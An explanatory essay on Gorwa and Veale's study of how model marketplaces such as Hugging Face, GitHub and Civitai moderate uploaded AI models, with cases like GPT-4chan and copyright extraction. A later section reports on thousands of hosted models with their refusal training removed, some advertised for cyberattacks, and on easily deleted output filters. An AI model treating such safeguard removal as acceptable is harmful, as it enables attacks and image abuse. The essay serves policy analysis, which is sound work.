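# Moderating Model Marketplaces: Gorwa and Veale on Hugging Face and other platforms that host AI models

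## What model marketplaces are and what the paper claims

A model marketplace is a website where outside developers can upload AI models for other people to download or use. The best known, Hugging Face, hosts about 3 million models. Like any site that accepts uploads, a marketplace has to decide what may stay up. In *Moderating model marketplaces*, Gorwa and Veale (2024) set out to describe how these sites decide and why they find it hard. Robert Gorwa is a political scientist at the WZB Berlin Social Science Center, and Michael Veale teaches technology law at University College London. They posted a first version in November 2023, and the journal *Law, Innovation and Technology* published the article the following year. The article begins with a language model called GPT-4chan.

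### The GPT-4chan episode

Yannic Kilcher, an AI researcher with a popular YouTube channel, made GPT-4chan by further training GPT-J, a freely downloadable language model, on posts from /pol/, a board on the anonymous forum 4chan where racist and antisemitic talk is routine. The posts came from an existing dataset and dated from 2016 to 2019. The resulting model wrote like the board's regulars. Kilcher then used it to run bots on the same board, and they wrote over 30,000 posts in a few days, about half of them within 24 hours, according to The Gradient (2022), an online magazine about AI. On 3 June 2022, he published a video about the project and released the model on Hugging Face, where visitors could download it or try it in their browsers.

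Complaints arrived quickly. In *Decision to Post*, the first thread on the model's discussion page, a user called KCramer saw the point of building and testing such a model, but not of letting it post unfiltered. Lauren Oakden-Rayner, a doctor and AI safety researcher, wanted Hugging Face to treat the model as hospitals treat patient data, by requiring researchers to register, describe their project and sign an agreement before they got a copy. Kilcher replied that Hugging Face was only "storage space" for the model and the wrong place for the argument, and asked for one concrete harm that GPT-4chan made possible and older free models did not. The Gradient reasonably answered that someone could build a hate-speech bot on GPT-J, but Kilcher had already done a good part of the work for them.

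Clément Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, then joined the thread and called the bot experiment "pretty bad and inappropriate". He said that, after much internal debate, the company would keep the model up on two conditions. The model's page and the video had to carry clear warnings about the model's limitations and the board its training text came from, and the browser demo had to be removed. His reasons were mostly about research. People could study what training on such text does to a model, and GPT-4chan had beaten GPT-3 on TruthfulQA, a benchmark of whether models repeat common falsehoods. The second reason was weak because, as The Gradient pointed out, these models all score worse than random guessing on the multiple-choice version of that test, so a model can improve its score simply by forgetting things and answering more randomly.

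Several users then asked Hugging Face to suspend downloads of GPT-4chan until it could restrict them. The company rushed out gating, a feature it had been working on that makes users log in, accept terms or get approval before they can download a model, and applied it to GPT-4chan. Soon afterwards staff blocked access altogether and posted a notice listing hate speech, spam and harassment among the misuses of the model. They did not explain in the notice what had changed since Delangue's post. By then people had downloaded the model more than 1,400 times, and some had posted copies elsewhere.

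Kilcher contacted Hugging Face before the release, when gating was not yet ready. Lewis Tunstall, who worked there, later wrote that the company probably should have asked Kilcher to wait.

One user objected to the block, arguing that "a model is a tool". Gorwa and Veale take this objection seriously. It is about half right, because a model can also contain content, and much of their article follows from that.

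### What counts as a marketplace

A model marketplace lets third parties upload models, and this is its defining feature. Gorwa and Veale contrast marketplaces with Midjourney, a popular image generator whose users can request pictures but cannot add a model of their own. Midjourney therefore chooses every model it offers, whereas a marketplace's operator may know nothing about a model until a stranger has uploaded it. Despite the word "marketplace", the definition has little to do with money, and GPT-4chan, for example, was free to download.

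People mostly upload weights to model marketplaces. A model's weights, or parameters, are the numbers adjusted during training that determine what the model does with an input. GPT-J has six billion of them. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download and run, whatever its licence says. The Open Source Initiative's *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness* cautions that a model can be publicly available without being open in any meaningful sense. For example, a developer may publish the weights but keep the training data private.

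Open weights make fine-tuning possible, which means training an existing model further on a smaller dataset for a narrower purpose. The expensive part, teaching a model to write English or draw a face, is already done, so one person with a rented computer can often do the rest. GPT-4chan is an example. Fine-tuning is a major reason marketplaces fill up so fast, and it also means that the company behind the original model may never hear of the version that causes trouble.

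Gorwa and Veale study three platforms, which were built to host different things. Hugging Face hosts models of every kind, including text, image and speech models, along with datasets and "Spaces", which are hosted applications that let visitors run a model in the browser. Each model has its own repository, which is a page with a file store.

GitHub hosts software of all kinds, including AI projects. The Open Source Initiative, citing Stanford's AI Index, reports that it had over 5 million AI projects in late 2025, up from a million in 2020. A GitHub repository often holds the code that trains or runs a model, while the weights are stored elsewhere. For example, one person who copied GPT-4chan put the small files on GitHub and the model itself on the Internet Archive.

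Civitai specialises in models that generate images. Most of its uploads are fine-tuned versions of a few open image models, such as Stable Diffusion, made to produce a certain style, character or person. Its disputes tend to be about pictures, often of real people.

### Hosting a model and running one

Delangue's first offer, to keep the model but drop the demo, depends on a distinction that matters throughout the article. A platform can let users download a model's files, or it can run the model and give them only the results. Hugging Face does both, sometimes on the same page.

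Hosting a model means storing its files and sending a copy to anyone who requests one. At two bytes per parameter, a model the size of GPT-J takes up about 12 gigabytes. Anyone who downloads it and has a good enough graphics card can run it at home, offline, indefinitely. Deleting the model from the platform prevents new downloads there, but people who already have a copy can still use it, alter it or pass it on. Gating limits who can download a model but has no effect on copies already downloaded.

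When the platform runs the model, the weights never leave its servers. A visitor types a prompt into the browser, the servers run the model on it, and only the output is sent back. The platform can refuse some prompts, limit how many a person sends, keep a log, or shut the service off for everyone at once.

One commenter in KCramer's thread thought removing the demo missed the main danger, because a demo produces one text at a time and anyone who wants to flood a forum needs the model itself. That seems right about a determined spammer. But Delangue's stated aim was only to avoid making the model easier to use, and losing the demo probably did make a difference to a curious teenager with an ordinary laptop. Platforms have the most complete control over demos, but removing one mainly affects the people least equipped to do harm at scale.

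### How large Hugging Face has become

Hugging Face had over 300,000 model repositories when Gorwa and Veale counted them in August 2023. For 2025, the company reported more than 2 million public models and 13 million users in *State of Open Source on Hugging Face* (2026). The number of public model repositories rose from 2.43 million in January 2026 to 2.96 million in August, according to theCUBE Research's *Open Models Are Becoming Infrastructure, Not Just Alternatives* (2026). The chipmaker Nvidia has agreed to buy the platform, and in September its CEO, Jensen Huang, reported more than 3 million models and more than 18 million users in *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face* (2026).

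That is roughly a tenfold increase in three years, but the 3 million models are not all separate inventions. In May 2026 Hugging Face (2026) added a switch to its Models page that hides everything except original base models. The hidden entries include fine-tuned models, adapters (small add-on files that modify a larger model), merges of several models, and quantized versions, which are compressed copies with less precise numbers. These variants still make work for moderators, because a compressed copy of a banned model has its own repository and stays up until somebody finds it.

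The pace of growth matters as much as the total number of repositories. The 2026 figures imply a net gain of more than 2,000 repositories a day, so very few uploads can now get the attention that GPT-4chan did, when the chief executive replied personally after a long internal debate.

### The thesis

Gorwa and Veale call Hugging Face a "potentially influential 'chokepoint'". A chokepoint here is an intermediary on which so many people depend that a rule applied there reaches most of them. Governments have long looked for chokepoints on the internet because it is easier to deal with one payment company or app store than with a million users.

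Later evidence mostly supports the description. *Economies of Open Intelligence*, an analysis of 2.2 billion model downloads between June 2020 and August 2025, calls Hugging Face the primary global platform for sharing open-weight models since 2019. The downloads all come from Hugging Face, so they show which models dominate there but not how much traffic goes to its rivals. Dependence is easier to see in a single case. The research institute Ai2 (2026) announced in August that Hugging Face was roughly tripling Ai2's storage, to nearly two petabytes, and lifting the usual limits on its traffic. A lab with that much material on one host would probably be reluctant to move. The word "potentially" is still warranted, since anyone can copy an open-weight model to another site.

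Gorwa and Veale's central claim is that these hosts already govern, acting as "rule-makers, adjudicators, and enforcers". The GPT-4chan case fits this description closely. Delangue's two conditions amounted to a rule written for one model. The company weighed the case in private, then enforced its own decision with a gate that its engineers finished while the argument was still going on. A state would normally give these jobs to separate bodies and would usually write the rule beforehand.

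The law also did little to guide the decision. Platform law in the European Union and American copyright law rely heavily on notice and takedown. A host is not liable for what its users upload as long as it does not know that something illegal is there. Once it receives a proper notice, it must remove the material promptly or risk losing that protection. This procedure applies only to illegal material. Oakden-Rayner and the others were complaining about research ethics and likely harm, and a file of numbers that can produce racist posts is not obviously unlawful in itself.

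AI law doesn't cover model marketplaces well. The EU's AI Act, the most prominent example, places most of its duties on those who develop or deploy AI systems, and a company that only stores other people's models fits neither description well. Gorwa and Veale place model marketplaces between the two bodies of law, making consequential decisions about AI under rules designed for other businesses.

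Gorwa and Veale write that models present "one of the trickiest platform governance challenges seen to date". That judgement is hard to test, but the reasoning behind it doesn't depend on the superlative. They also examine what the industry has tried so far (licences, restrictions on access and use, automated moderation, and policies that companies develop in the open) and find these practices important but limited. The article closes with ideas for how platforms could become a "careful, fair, and proportionate regulatory access point", in effect a chokepoint. It addresses how a host should treat the models people upload, and proposes no rule on whether developers should release weights in the first place.

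### How they studied it

Gorwa and Veale used public documents as evidence. They read the policies and terms of service of Hugging Face, GitHub and Civitai, and pieced together several incidents from forum threads and press reports. This was a sensible way to start on such a new subject, and it can establish what the rules were, what reasons a company gave in public, and that a platform gated or removed a model at least once.

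The paper cannot establish how often any of this happens. Staff may apply a rule in the terms of service every day or never have used it, and the text would be the same. Outsiders also cannot see how many notices a platform receives or rejects, or how many models it removes without anyone complaining.

The incidents are a biased sample because they are the ones that became public. GPT-4chan left an unusually full record because its uploader was famous, experts were angry, and Hugging Face's chief executive argued about it in an open thread. If staff quietly deleted an obscure model or left it up, there would be almost no record to study. The cases therefore show what platforms do under pressure, but they are a poor guide to routine moderation. They also date from a period when Hugging Face was far smaller. The company improvised access restrictions for one notorious model in 2022, but it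 may handle the same problem quite differently when it hosts 3 million models.

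## A model as content and as a tool

While a moderator reviewing a photograph mostly needs to know what it shows, one reviewing an AI model needs to know both what it contains and what people can do with it. In *Moderating Model Marketplaces*, Gorwa and Veale treat these as separate questions because a model can be harmless in one respect and alarming in the other. For example, a language model that has memorized a novel is a copyright problem even if nobody could use it to hurt anyone, and a model that writes computer attacks may contain no copyrighted work.

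### Memorisation and semantic reconstruction

A model has memorised a piece of its training data when someone can extract that text or image from it more or less intact. Researchers usually test this for text by giving the model the first part of a passage from the training data and checking whether it produces the rest. Gorwa and Veale cite a finding that GPT-J, the model GPT-4chan is built on, has memorised at least 1 per cent of its training data.

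Gorwa and Veale use the term "semantic reconstruction" for cases where a model produces the same idea, style or facts as its training data in a form that never appeared there. An image model can make a new picture in a living illustrator's style, a speech model can reproduce someone's voice saying words that person never said, and a language model can write a biography using facts from many different pages. Someone might not mind a model summarising their professional profiles, but object strongly if it adds old posts they wrote for friends in an online queer community. Nobody could find this problem by searching the training data, because the combined text isn't there.

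The law on reconstruction is patchy. Copyright does not protect facts, and courts have yet to settle how close an AI imitation may come to an artist's work. European data protection law goes further, covering any information that relates to an identifiable person, including opinions and false statements. It gives extra protection to some kinds of information, such as political views. A model could therefore cause legal trouble even if it contains no copied text.

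### The compressed-file argument

Gorwa and Veale compare a model that has memorised material to a compressed file. A ZIP file looks nothing like the photograph inside it, but everybody knows how to open one, so zipping an illegal photograph doesn't make it legal to share. If a model reproduces an illegal image or a copyrighted book just as readily, the model's host is in effect hosting the image or the book. Any other rule would let people share forbidden files legally by training a model on them. Notice and takedown would then apply to the model as it does to any other upload.

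The ZIP file analogy is convincing when retrieval is easy but weakens as retrieval gets harder. Gorwa and Veale therefore require the prompts to meet "some threshold of simplicity", though they don't say where the threshold lies. A ZIP file also lists its contents and gives the same ones to everyone who opens it, whereas a model has no such list and may return one passage nearly every time, another once in a thousand attempts, and most of its training data never. The analogy fails altogether for semantic reconstruction, since there was never an original file to unpack.

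### How much of a book is in there

In *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025) measured how easily text from 200 books could be retrieved from 14 open-weight models. The books came from Books3, a pirated collection that several developers are known to have trained on. Every ten characters through each book, they gave the model 50 tokens of the text (a token is a word or part of one) and calculated the probability that it would produce exactly the next 50.

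For text the model hasn't memorised, that probability is tiny, because it is the product of fifty probabilities. Even a model that gave each correct token a 90 per cent chance would get all fifty right only about 0.5 per cent of the time (0.9 to the power of 50). Cooper and colleagues counted a passage as extracted if the probability was at least 0.1 per cent. To check that this threshold wasn't too lenient, they ran the same procedure on books published after the models' training had ended. Apart from copyright notices and popular quotations, nothing came close to the threshold.

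Most of the models had not memorised most of the books. The main exception was Meta's Llama 3.1 70B. It had memorised only about 0.6 per cent of Books3 passages on average, but the passages Cooper and colleagues could extract from it covered about 96 per cent of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*. For *Sandman Slim*, a novel by one of the writers who sued Meta, the figure was below 0.4 per cent in every model. An average like GPT-J's 1 per cent is therefore a poor guide to how much of any particular author's book a model has memorised.

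They then generated a near-exact copy of all 304 pages of *Harry Potter* in one go, starting from "Mr. and Mrs. D" and using about a hundred lines of ordinary code. That is very close to opening a ZIP file. For most books, though, someone using the passage-by-passage method would already need half the book to get the other half, and might need a thousand tries for each passage without knowing which one was right. On this evidence, the compressed-file argument works for a few famous books in certain models, but not for most books.

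Closed models also memorise text. *Extracting books from production language models* (2026) describes how researchers extracted two whole books, *Harry Potter* and *1984*, almost word for word from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic does not offer for download. A company that runs its own model can filter its output, but every download of an open-weight model includes whatever the model has memorised. Cooper and colleagues point out that if a court held that Llama 3.1 70B was itself a copy of *Harry Potter*, a million downloads could count as a million infringing distributions. They see no good policy reason to treat open-weight models more harshly than closed ones, but copyright law might still do so.

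### Two rulings in November 2025

European courts addressed this question twice in one month. In London, the photo agency Getty Images had sued Stability AI for training its image model, Stable Diffusion, on Getty's photographs. Getty dropped its claim about the training because it had no evidence that the training took place in Britain. The remaining copyright claim in the High Court's *Getty Images -v- Stability AI* (2025) was that the model's weights were an "infringing copy" of the photographs.

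According to the law firm Wiggin (2025), the judge, Joanna Smith, agreed with Getty that an electronic file could be an infringing copy. But she held that something that has never contained a copy of a work cannot be an infringing copy of it, and that Stable Diffusion's weights do not store Getty's photographs, which Getty had already conceded. The ruling therefore settles much less than it seems to. An author who could show that a model can output a whole novel would bring a case based on different facts.

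Paul, Weiss' *Getty Images v Stability AI* reports that she also treated Stability's offer of the weights for download in Britain, together with the downloads that followed, as "importation". That could matter to marketplaces if someone later proves that a model does hold a copy. But Stability was distributing its own model, and a court might treat a site that stores other people's uploads differently.

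A week after the London judgment, the Munich Regional Court ruled against OpenAI in a case brought by GEMA, the German music rights society. It found that OpenAI's models had memorised the lyrics of nine songs and reproduced them in response to simple prompts, and held that lyrics fixed in a model's parameters are a reproduction under German copyright law. At least part of the apparent contradiction between the two decisions comes from their different facts. GEMA could point to outputs containing the lyrics, while Getty accepted that its pictures weren't stored in the model.

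The Munich judgment could still be appealed when the court issued it, and Getty's appeal was due before the Court of Appeal in November 2026, according to Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty’s appeal won’t address all UK AI copyright questions*. An adviser to the EU's highest court has suggested that Google could be liable when its Gemini model gives infringing answers, as Law360's *AI Developers Get Warning Shot With EU Google Opinion* reports. That opinion is about outputs, so it matters more to a platform that runs models than to one that only stores them.

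### Data "capable of conversion"

British law on child abuse images makes it very hard to separate content from tools. The Protection of Children Act 1978 covers indecent "pseudo-photographs", images that look like photographs of a child but may be computer-generated. It also covers data "capable of conversion" into one. That wording obviously covers a compressed image file, and Gorwa and Veale think that in some conditions it would cover a generative model too.

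They are probably right, but it is hard to say how far the wording should reach. A model fine-tuned on abuse images that produces more of them when asked clearly fits it. But a general image model that a determined user could get to produce such images is also literally "capable" of doing so, and a literal reading would make many ordinary image models contraband. A court could avoid this by asking how much the user has to add, which is again the threshold of simplicity.

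Gorwa and Veale ask the same question about sexual images of real adults. Does a model become legally equivalent to an image when someone bundles it with a prompt that produces the image, when someone publicises such a prompt, or simply when the model could produce the image? In the first two cases, a host at least has a prompt to look for. In the third, the host would have to test every image model it stores, and testing whether a model can produce child abuse images would generally be a crime.

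### Three ways to judge a tool

Most harmful uses of models fall outside such laws, so moderators have to decide for themselves what makes a tool unacceptable. Gorwa and Veale describe three approaches.

A moderator can look at a model's intended use, which resembles the legal idea of intent. The evidence is easy to find in the model's name, its description, and its model card, a page on which the developer documents what the model is for. This works well when uploaders are candid, but anyone who learns the rule can rewrite the description to avoid it. Moderators may also remove a legitimate model because an honest security researcher put "offensive" in the title, which is common in that field.

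Realised misuse is closer to liability based on knowledge, because the moderator acts after learning that somebody has misused the model, whatever its developer intended. The evidence has to come from victims, the police or the press, and it has to connect the harm to one particular model. That connection is hard to establish when the model ran on somebody's own computer and left no record with the host. By the time the evidence arrives, many people already have copies. Someone will nearly always have misused a popular general-purpose model, so a strict moderator could remove models largely because they are widely used.

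The last approach is to judge a model by its likely use, considering what it can do and how bad that would be for society. Gorwa and Veale compare this to strict liability, under which neither intent nor knowledge matters. The comparison is a bit loose, since weighing probabilities and harms is more like assessing negligence. Of these approaches, only this one can work before anyone gets hurt, but it requires capability tests and some skill at forecasting. A nervous moderator would delete far too much, and a relaxed one almost nothing, because almost any capable model could do something terrible and almost any model has some good use.

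### What a host in the EU has to know

Notice and takedown depends on what the host knows, and the EU's Digital Services Act sets the standard at "actual knowledge or awareness". The knowledge must be specific, so knowing in general that some users upload illegal things isn't enough. It can come from the host's own detection systems or from a complaint. A complaint counts if it is precise enough for a "diligent economic operator", roughly a reasonably careful business, to recognise the illegality without a detailed legal or factual investigation. This test is meant to keep platforms from having to act as judges.

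This works for a pirated film, which an employee can recognise in ten seconds. It can easily go wrong when a novelist complains that a model contains her book and attaches a scientific paper to prove it. Cooper (2026), lead author on the book study, shows this in *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright*. The critique addresses a 2026 paper which reported that fine-tuned models could reproduce up to 85 to 90 per cent of some books.

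The method behind that figure counted any match of five consecutive words, although the field's usual minimum is 50 tokens, or about 37 words. The prompts included detailed summaries of the passages, which could have given away the wording. The researchers reported no control tests to show how many matches were coincidental. Cooper accepts that some of the paper's other results, with unbroken runs of hundreds of words, are real. People preparing copyright lawsuits had already been in touch, wanting to cite the paper.

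Even a careful business couldn't tell whether such a complaint is sound just by reading it. A host that can't evaluate the evidence may not have "knowledge" in the legal sense, in which case a sound complaint fails. Or it may remove the model to be safe, even if the complaint is unfounded. Gorwa and Veale doubt that evidence needing scientific analysis would meet the threshold for an ordinary social media post, but model marketplaces will sometimes have to act on such evidence. To help with this, they propose evidence packs, which are standard forms for complaints about models.

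### GitHub's earlier cases

GitHub had to judge dual-use tools long before sharing AI models became common. In October 2020 the Recording Industry Association of America demanded that it remove youtube-dl, a popular program for downloading videos from YouTube and other sites, under an American law against offering technology designed to get around copyright protection. GitHub took the program down, then restored it after an outcry, apparently because lawyers advised that youtube-dl used ordinary web technology and didn't get around any protection in the legal sense.

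The youtube-dl case was nominally about intended use, supposedly the easy test, but the program's description could not settle it. GitHub needed people who understood both the statute and how YouTube delivers video. Actual misuse would have counted against youtube-dl, since some people surely used it to copy music, and a strict test of likely use would have ruled out all video downloaders. GitHub then set up a $1 million fund to help developers contest claims like the one against youtube-dl. According to Gorwa and Veale, by September 2023 it had offered to connect developers with legal help in more than forty cases.

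In 2021, by contrast, GitHub removed a researcher's code that demonstrated how to exploit four flaws in Exchange, the email server software made by GitHub's owner, Microsoft. Security researchers normally publish such demonstrations once a fix is out, so the code was acceptable if judged by its intended use. Hacking groups were already attacking the flaws, but this did not show that anyone had used this particular code. The code's likely use is a better justification for removing it, but would also justify removing Metasploit, a collection of working exploits that GitHub hosts and professional testers rely on.

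After complaints from the security community, GitHub consulted on a new policy. The draft would have banned malware that supported ongoing attacks. The narrower final version focused on cases where attackers use GitHub's own servers to deliver malware. This rule applies to actual misuse, and it is quite clever because GitHub can find most of the evidence on those servers.

GitHub treated Faceswap and DeepNude differently. Faceswap puts one person's face onto another's in a video. Its developers wrote that it was not for "inappropriate content". But some of them contributed from anonymous accounts, which is odd on a site where people build reputations and suggests they knew how others would use the software. GitHub left it up, and for a while seems to have required users to log in before downloading it. DeepNude, from 2019, replaced a woman's clothes in a photograph with a naked body and worked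 only on pictures of women. After its creator withdrew it, others posted copies, which GitHub removed.

DeepNude and faceswap could both help someone make non-consensual intimate imagery, so neither does well on likely use, and faceswap also does badly on realised misuse. The obvious difference between them is intended use, but GitHub said it removed DeepNude for breaking its ban on sexually obscene content. It was applying a rule for pictures to software that produces them. GitHub's later wording, on content "associated with" sexual exploitation, is vague enough to avoid this problem. Enforcement was incomplete even in this clear case, since Gorwa and Veale could still find copies of DeepNude on GitHub in the autumn of 2023.

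### Models with their safeguards removed

Developers usually train a model to refuse dangerous requests, but if its weights are open, other people can undo that training. Stokel-Walker (2026) reported in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, for the news site Transformer, that in July 2026 Hugging Face hosted more than 6,500 models with tags indicating that someone had done this. The platform's content policy prohibits models designed to disrupt systems, gain unauthorised access or generate malicious code. In early October, Hugging Face took down one model whose name advertised it for cyberattacks. Other models that were advertised for attacks stayed up, including one whose makers said they had tested it by generating ransomware. The company did not answer questions about why it had treated the models differently.

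"Designed to" refers to intended use, and by that test the October removal was correct. Removing the similar models would have been correct too, but Hugging Face gave no explanation, so we can't tell whether it had a reason to keep them or hadn't got round to them. The same developer also offered another version of the same underlying model, with no mention of attacks in its name, to anyone who accepted certain conditions. A rule that depends on the label encourages developers to offer such models under neutral names.

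For most of the 6,500 models, the label does not settle the question, because removing a model's refusals does not show that anyone wants to attack a computer. The developer of one tool for removing refusals told Stokel-Walker that the result is just "an answering machine". Evidence of actual misuse is also little help, because someone would have to trace an attack back to a file running on the attacker's own machine.

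There is some evidence about likely use. In September Anthropic tested a leading open-weight model and found that it could write working exploits for known browser flaws in 12 per cent of attempts. In separate tests, removing its restrictions made it comply with every harmful request. But the original model already has the capability, and removing the safeguards only makes it comply. A moderator concerned with likely use would therefore have to consider the original as well, since a determined criminal can remove the safeguards at home. Alan Woodward, a security expert at the University of Surrey, accepts this but still sees a difference between what such a person can do alone and a platform that offers ready-made versions to everybody. That seems right, and it supports acting on the variants even though this won't stop the most capable attackers.

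### Face-swap apps

Apple and Google have also relied on intended use, removing apps marketed for "undressing" people in photographs. In *Dual-Use AI Face Swap Apps Are Mostly Unsafe*, Daffalla, Chao and Zeng (2026) measured what this approach misses. They found 420 face-swap apps in the two stores and tested the 155 that let a user combine any two pictures. In each app, they tried to put a clothed person's face onto a nude body, using four pairs of AI-generated images that varied by sex and skin tone.

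Seventy per cent of the apps had no technical safeguard against this (80 per cent of those from Apple's store and 59 per cent of those from Google's). None described itself as an undressing app, so a store that checks only descriptions will find no problem with any of them.

The audit also suggests that judging by likely use is more practical for these apps than for models in general. The harm was narrow and well defined, so the researchers could check an app with four pairs of pictures, and a store's reviewers could do the same before listing it. Stores would not have to ban face-swapping either. Daffalla and colleagues want platforms and lawmakers to require filters that block nude images, which would still let people put their friends' faces on film posters. A marketplace could require such a filter on a demo it runs itself, but users can delete a filter that comes with downloadable weights.

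## How platforms moderate models, and how well it works

Marketplaces rarely delete a model that has a plausible good use. In *Moderating Model Marketplaces*, Gorwa and Veale find that marketplaces usually make the model harder to access, rely on its licence, add filters, or debate the rules in public instead.

### Friction

Friction is anything that makes a model harder to get or use without removing it. A host can switch off a model's demo, as Hugging Face first proposed for GPT-4chan, or disable the one-click option for running the model on Amazon's or Microsoft's servers. It can also require an account, as Civitai does for much of its sexual content, or leave the model out of its lists of popular models. Hugging Face's policy mentions limiting a model's visibility, but the company doesn't routinely announce when it does this, and outsiders can't tell how often it happens.

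Hugging Face displays a warning on a model's page if the uploader has tagged the model "not-for-all-audiences", according to ConductAtlas, a site that tracks companies' terms and policies. Visitors can click past the warning.

Gating is stronger, at least in principle. An uploader can require people to accept terms and give their contact details before they download a model, but marketplaces did not verify those details when Gorwa and Veale were writing. They suggest that such a gate may be closer to "friction theatre" than to a real barrier. Hugging Face used a stricter gate for Meta's Llama 2 in 2023, releasing the files only to people whose email addresses were on a list that Meta supplied. Hobbyists who fine-tune models probably don't have the resources to vet applicants as a company like Meta can.

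A model can spread beyond its approved users even when gating is well run. Meta restricted its first LLaMA model to researchers, but copies soon appeared on BitTorrent, a file-sharing network. Hugging Face's staff wrote that they "couldn't identify a licensing / gating mechanism" that would limit GPT-4chan to research.

How well making a model harder to use prevents harm depends on the kind of harm. Removing an easy demo should do more against image abuse than against spam. Losing the demo hardly hinders a spammer, but someone who wants a fake nude picture of a classmate may not know how to run a model at home, and one picture is enough to do serious damage.

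### Licences

Developers can attach conditions to the licence that permits others to use their model. Behavioural-use licences, such as the OpenRAIL family, forbid particular uses. The OpenRAIL terms that Gorwa and Veale examine forbid predicting who will commit crimes, predicting people's health to price their insurance, and making realistic depictions of people or events without disclosing that they are synthetic. Anyone who does any of these things, or lets a third party under their control do them, loses permission to use the model.

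Hugging Face has promoted these licences, and their share of its model repositories rose from 0.54 per cent in late September 2022 to 9.81 per cent four months later. The site also lets uploaders require people to click to accept a licence before downloading a model. Courts generally give more weight to terms that someone has actively accepted than to terms merely included in a file.

Hugging Face's 2023 content policy restricted anything that violates "an applicable License", which makes the company an enforcer of other people's conditions. This has some logic, since hosts already remove uploads that infringe copyright, and breaking a licence may also be infringement. But an ordinary copyright complaint concerns a file the host can see on its own site, while OpenRAIL's conditions mostly concern what people do after they download the file. Hugging Face has no way of noticing, for example,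 that an insurer is using a model to set premiums.

The terms can be hard to apply even when moderators can see the evidence. A moderator reviewing a pornographic version of an image model would have to decide whether its pictures count as "realistic". The same vagueness could help a woman get a model of herself taken down or a politician get satire removed.

Hugging Face also lets uploaders choose any licence already used on the site, and some have unusual terms. The licence for Falcon 180B, a language model from Abu Dhabi, bans harming "living beings in any way", which arguably rules out use by a pest-control company. The licence for Baichuan 2, a Chinese model, exists only in Chinese and requires users to obey Chinese law. Llama 2's licence ends if the user brings a copyright claim against Meta over the model.

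If the developer who wrote a licence doesn't enforce it, enforcement is left to the platform. Gorwa and Veale think licences then become "more expensive, less consistent, and more narrowly applicable forms of content moderation". That seems right, because the platform still has to judge each model, but under a rule somebody else wrote.

### The Xi Jinping singing models

In 2023 Hugging Face, the largest model marketplace, removed a repository named "XiJinPing_Singing", which apparently let users make China's leader sing whatever they liked. It also removed one named after Winnie-the-Pooh, a character often used to mock Xi. The singing model seems to have used a free voice-conversion program whose developers wrote a custom licence forbidding illegal, religious and political activities. Hugging Face's staff cited that clause as their reason for removing the model, a piece of political satire.

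Hugging Face keeps a public list of the takedown requests it receives. But it redacted part of the 22 August 2023 request about the singing model, and it published no request for the Winnie-the-Pooh repository. After journalists reported on the first version of Gorwa and Veale's paper, the company revealed more of the singing model request and said that the rightsholder had made it. Outsiders don't know whether Chinese officials pressured the rightsholder or Hugging Face.

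If Hugging Face's account is accurate, it handled the case roughly as hosts handle any copyright complaint. That makes the decision easier to defend, but it also sets a worse precedent, because anyone who wants a satirical model removed can search its components for a licence that forbids political use. According to one press report, Hugging Face had not removed singing models of Joe Biden. Perhaps nobody had complained about those. If so, the ban on political use protects only people who have someone to complain on their behalf.

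GitHub received similar demands from China in 2021. An industry association in Beijing asked it to remove programs that imitated Xi's voice, saying they harmed "national honor and interest" and broke Chinese law. Many were still accessible from European addresses when Gorwa and Veale checked, so GitHub apparently refused to remove them worldwide. A host can answer a claim under Chinese law by blocking the material only in China, but a licence applies everywhere, so a host that accepts a claim based on a licence has little reason to keep the model up in any country.

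### Filters

A filter can check what a user asks for, what the model produces, or both. A simple input filter rejects prompts that contain certain words. An output filter usually runs a second model that blocks pictures that look explicit. Developers can also build limits into the model itself, for instance by leaving nude images out of the training data. Such limits are harder to undo than filters, but other people can often train the missing ability back in.

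Most filters are ordinary code wrapped around the model, so anyone who downloads both can delete the filter and keep the model. Stability AI's filter for Stable Diffusion combined keywords with image recognition and blurred any nudity it found. Fortune (2023) reported that users could get round it because the company publishes its code. Stability's spokesperson pointed out that its licence prohibits "any misuse for illegal or immoral purposes", so the company relies on the licence when users remove the filter.

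A platform that runs the model on its own servers can keep the filter in place. Moderation is still harder for it than for a social network, which can compare uploads with a database of known illegal pictures. A generated picture is new, so the filter has to classify it without a known match and will make mistakes. Civitai checks images with Rekognition, Amazon's image-recognition service. Gorwa and Veale found many complaints on Civitai's forums that automated checks removed legitimate models but left up serious violations, including some that depicted children.

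### Civitai's rules and conduct

Civitai opened in late 2022 with almost no moderation. Its staff told users on Reddit that they had copied the site's terms of service from a standard hosting agreement and that "none of us are lawyers". That winter the artist SamDoesArts complained about a model that imitated his style. Civitai emailed him that his complaint had inspired many more such models, and announced a contest to find the one that best "steals" his art. The prize was a print from his own shop. Staff later called the email a "snarky retort" meant to "further the conversation".

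The company published much fuller rules in mid-2023, around the time it was looking for investors. These banned sexual images of children and allowed pictures of real people only in clothes that would meet a "conservative high school dress code". A human reviewer had to approve new images made with a model of a real person, or of a minor, before they appeared on the site.

That review happened only if the uploader had marked the model as representing a real person or a minor, and someone making abuse images has an obvious reason not to do so. The news site 404 Media, whose 2023 investigation Gorwa and Veale draw on, also found users hiding a model's subject behind coded names. The company had fewer than ten reported employees and perhaps 25 million visits a month, so it could hardly have checked every upload by hand, but it chose a system that relied on uploaders to label their own models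 honestly.

Some of Civitai's other choices are harder to excuse. In November 2023 it extended its content rules to every image generated on the site, whether or not the user posted it. The same month, 404 Media reported that a new "bounty" system let users offer rewards for models of specific real people. Users responded to the stricter rules by saving copies of models, and one described spending an hour downloading celebrity models. Then, in April 2024, Civitai advertised Vault, a private storage service that offered much the same protection against moderation by letting users keep access to a model even after the site deleted it.

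### Rules made in public

Hugging Face's first terms of service, from 2021, said little about moderation except that the company could remove anything "at our sole discretion". Its August 2022 content policy had rules for comments, but for models it only invited a public discussion. In June 2023, the company introduced a list of restrictions covering both. In *Announcing our new Community Policy*, it explains that it built the rules around consent, including people's consent to how others represent them. It also added a button for reporting models and said it would consider where a model came from, how its developers handled it and how people had used it.

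Consulting users about a general rule can work on a platform of any size, and GitHub's malware policy became narrower and better after GitHub consulted its users. Debating individual decisions in public takes much more work. Hugging Face's *Ethics and Society Newsletter #3* describes weighing the tensions "for each context", with discussion open to staff and users. Kilcher and his critics had such a discussion about GPT-4chan, but Hugging Face is now too large to hold one over every disputed upload, and it doesn't always try. When it removed the Xi Jinping models, it also removed their discussion pages, although outsiders badly needed an explanation.

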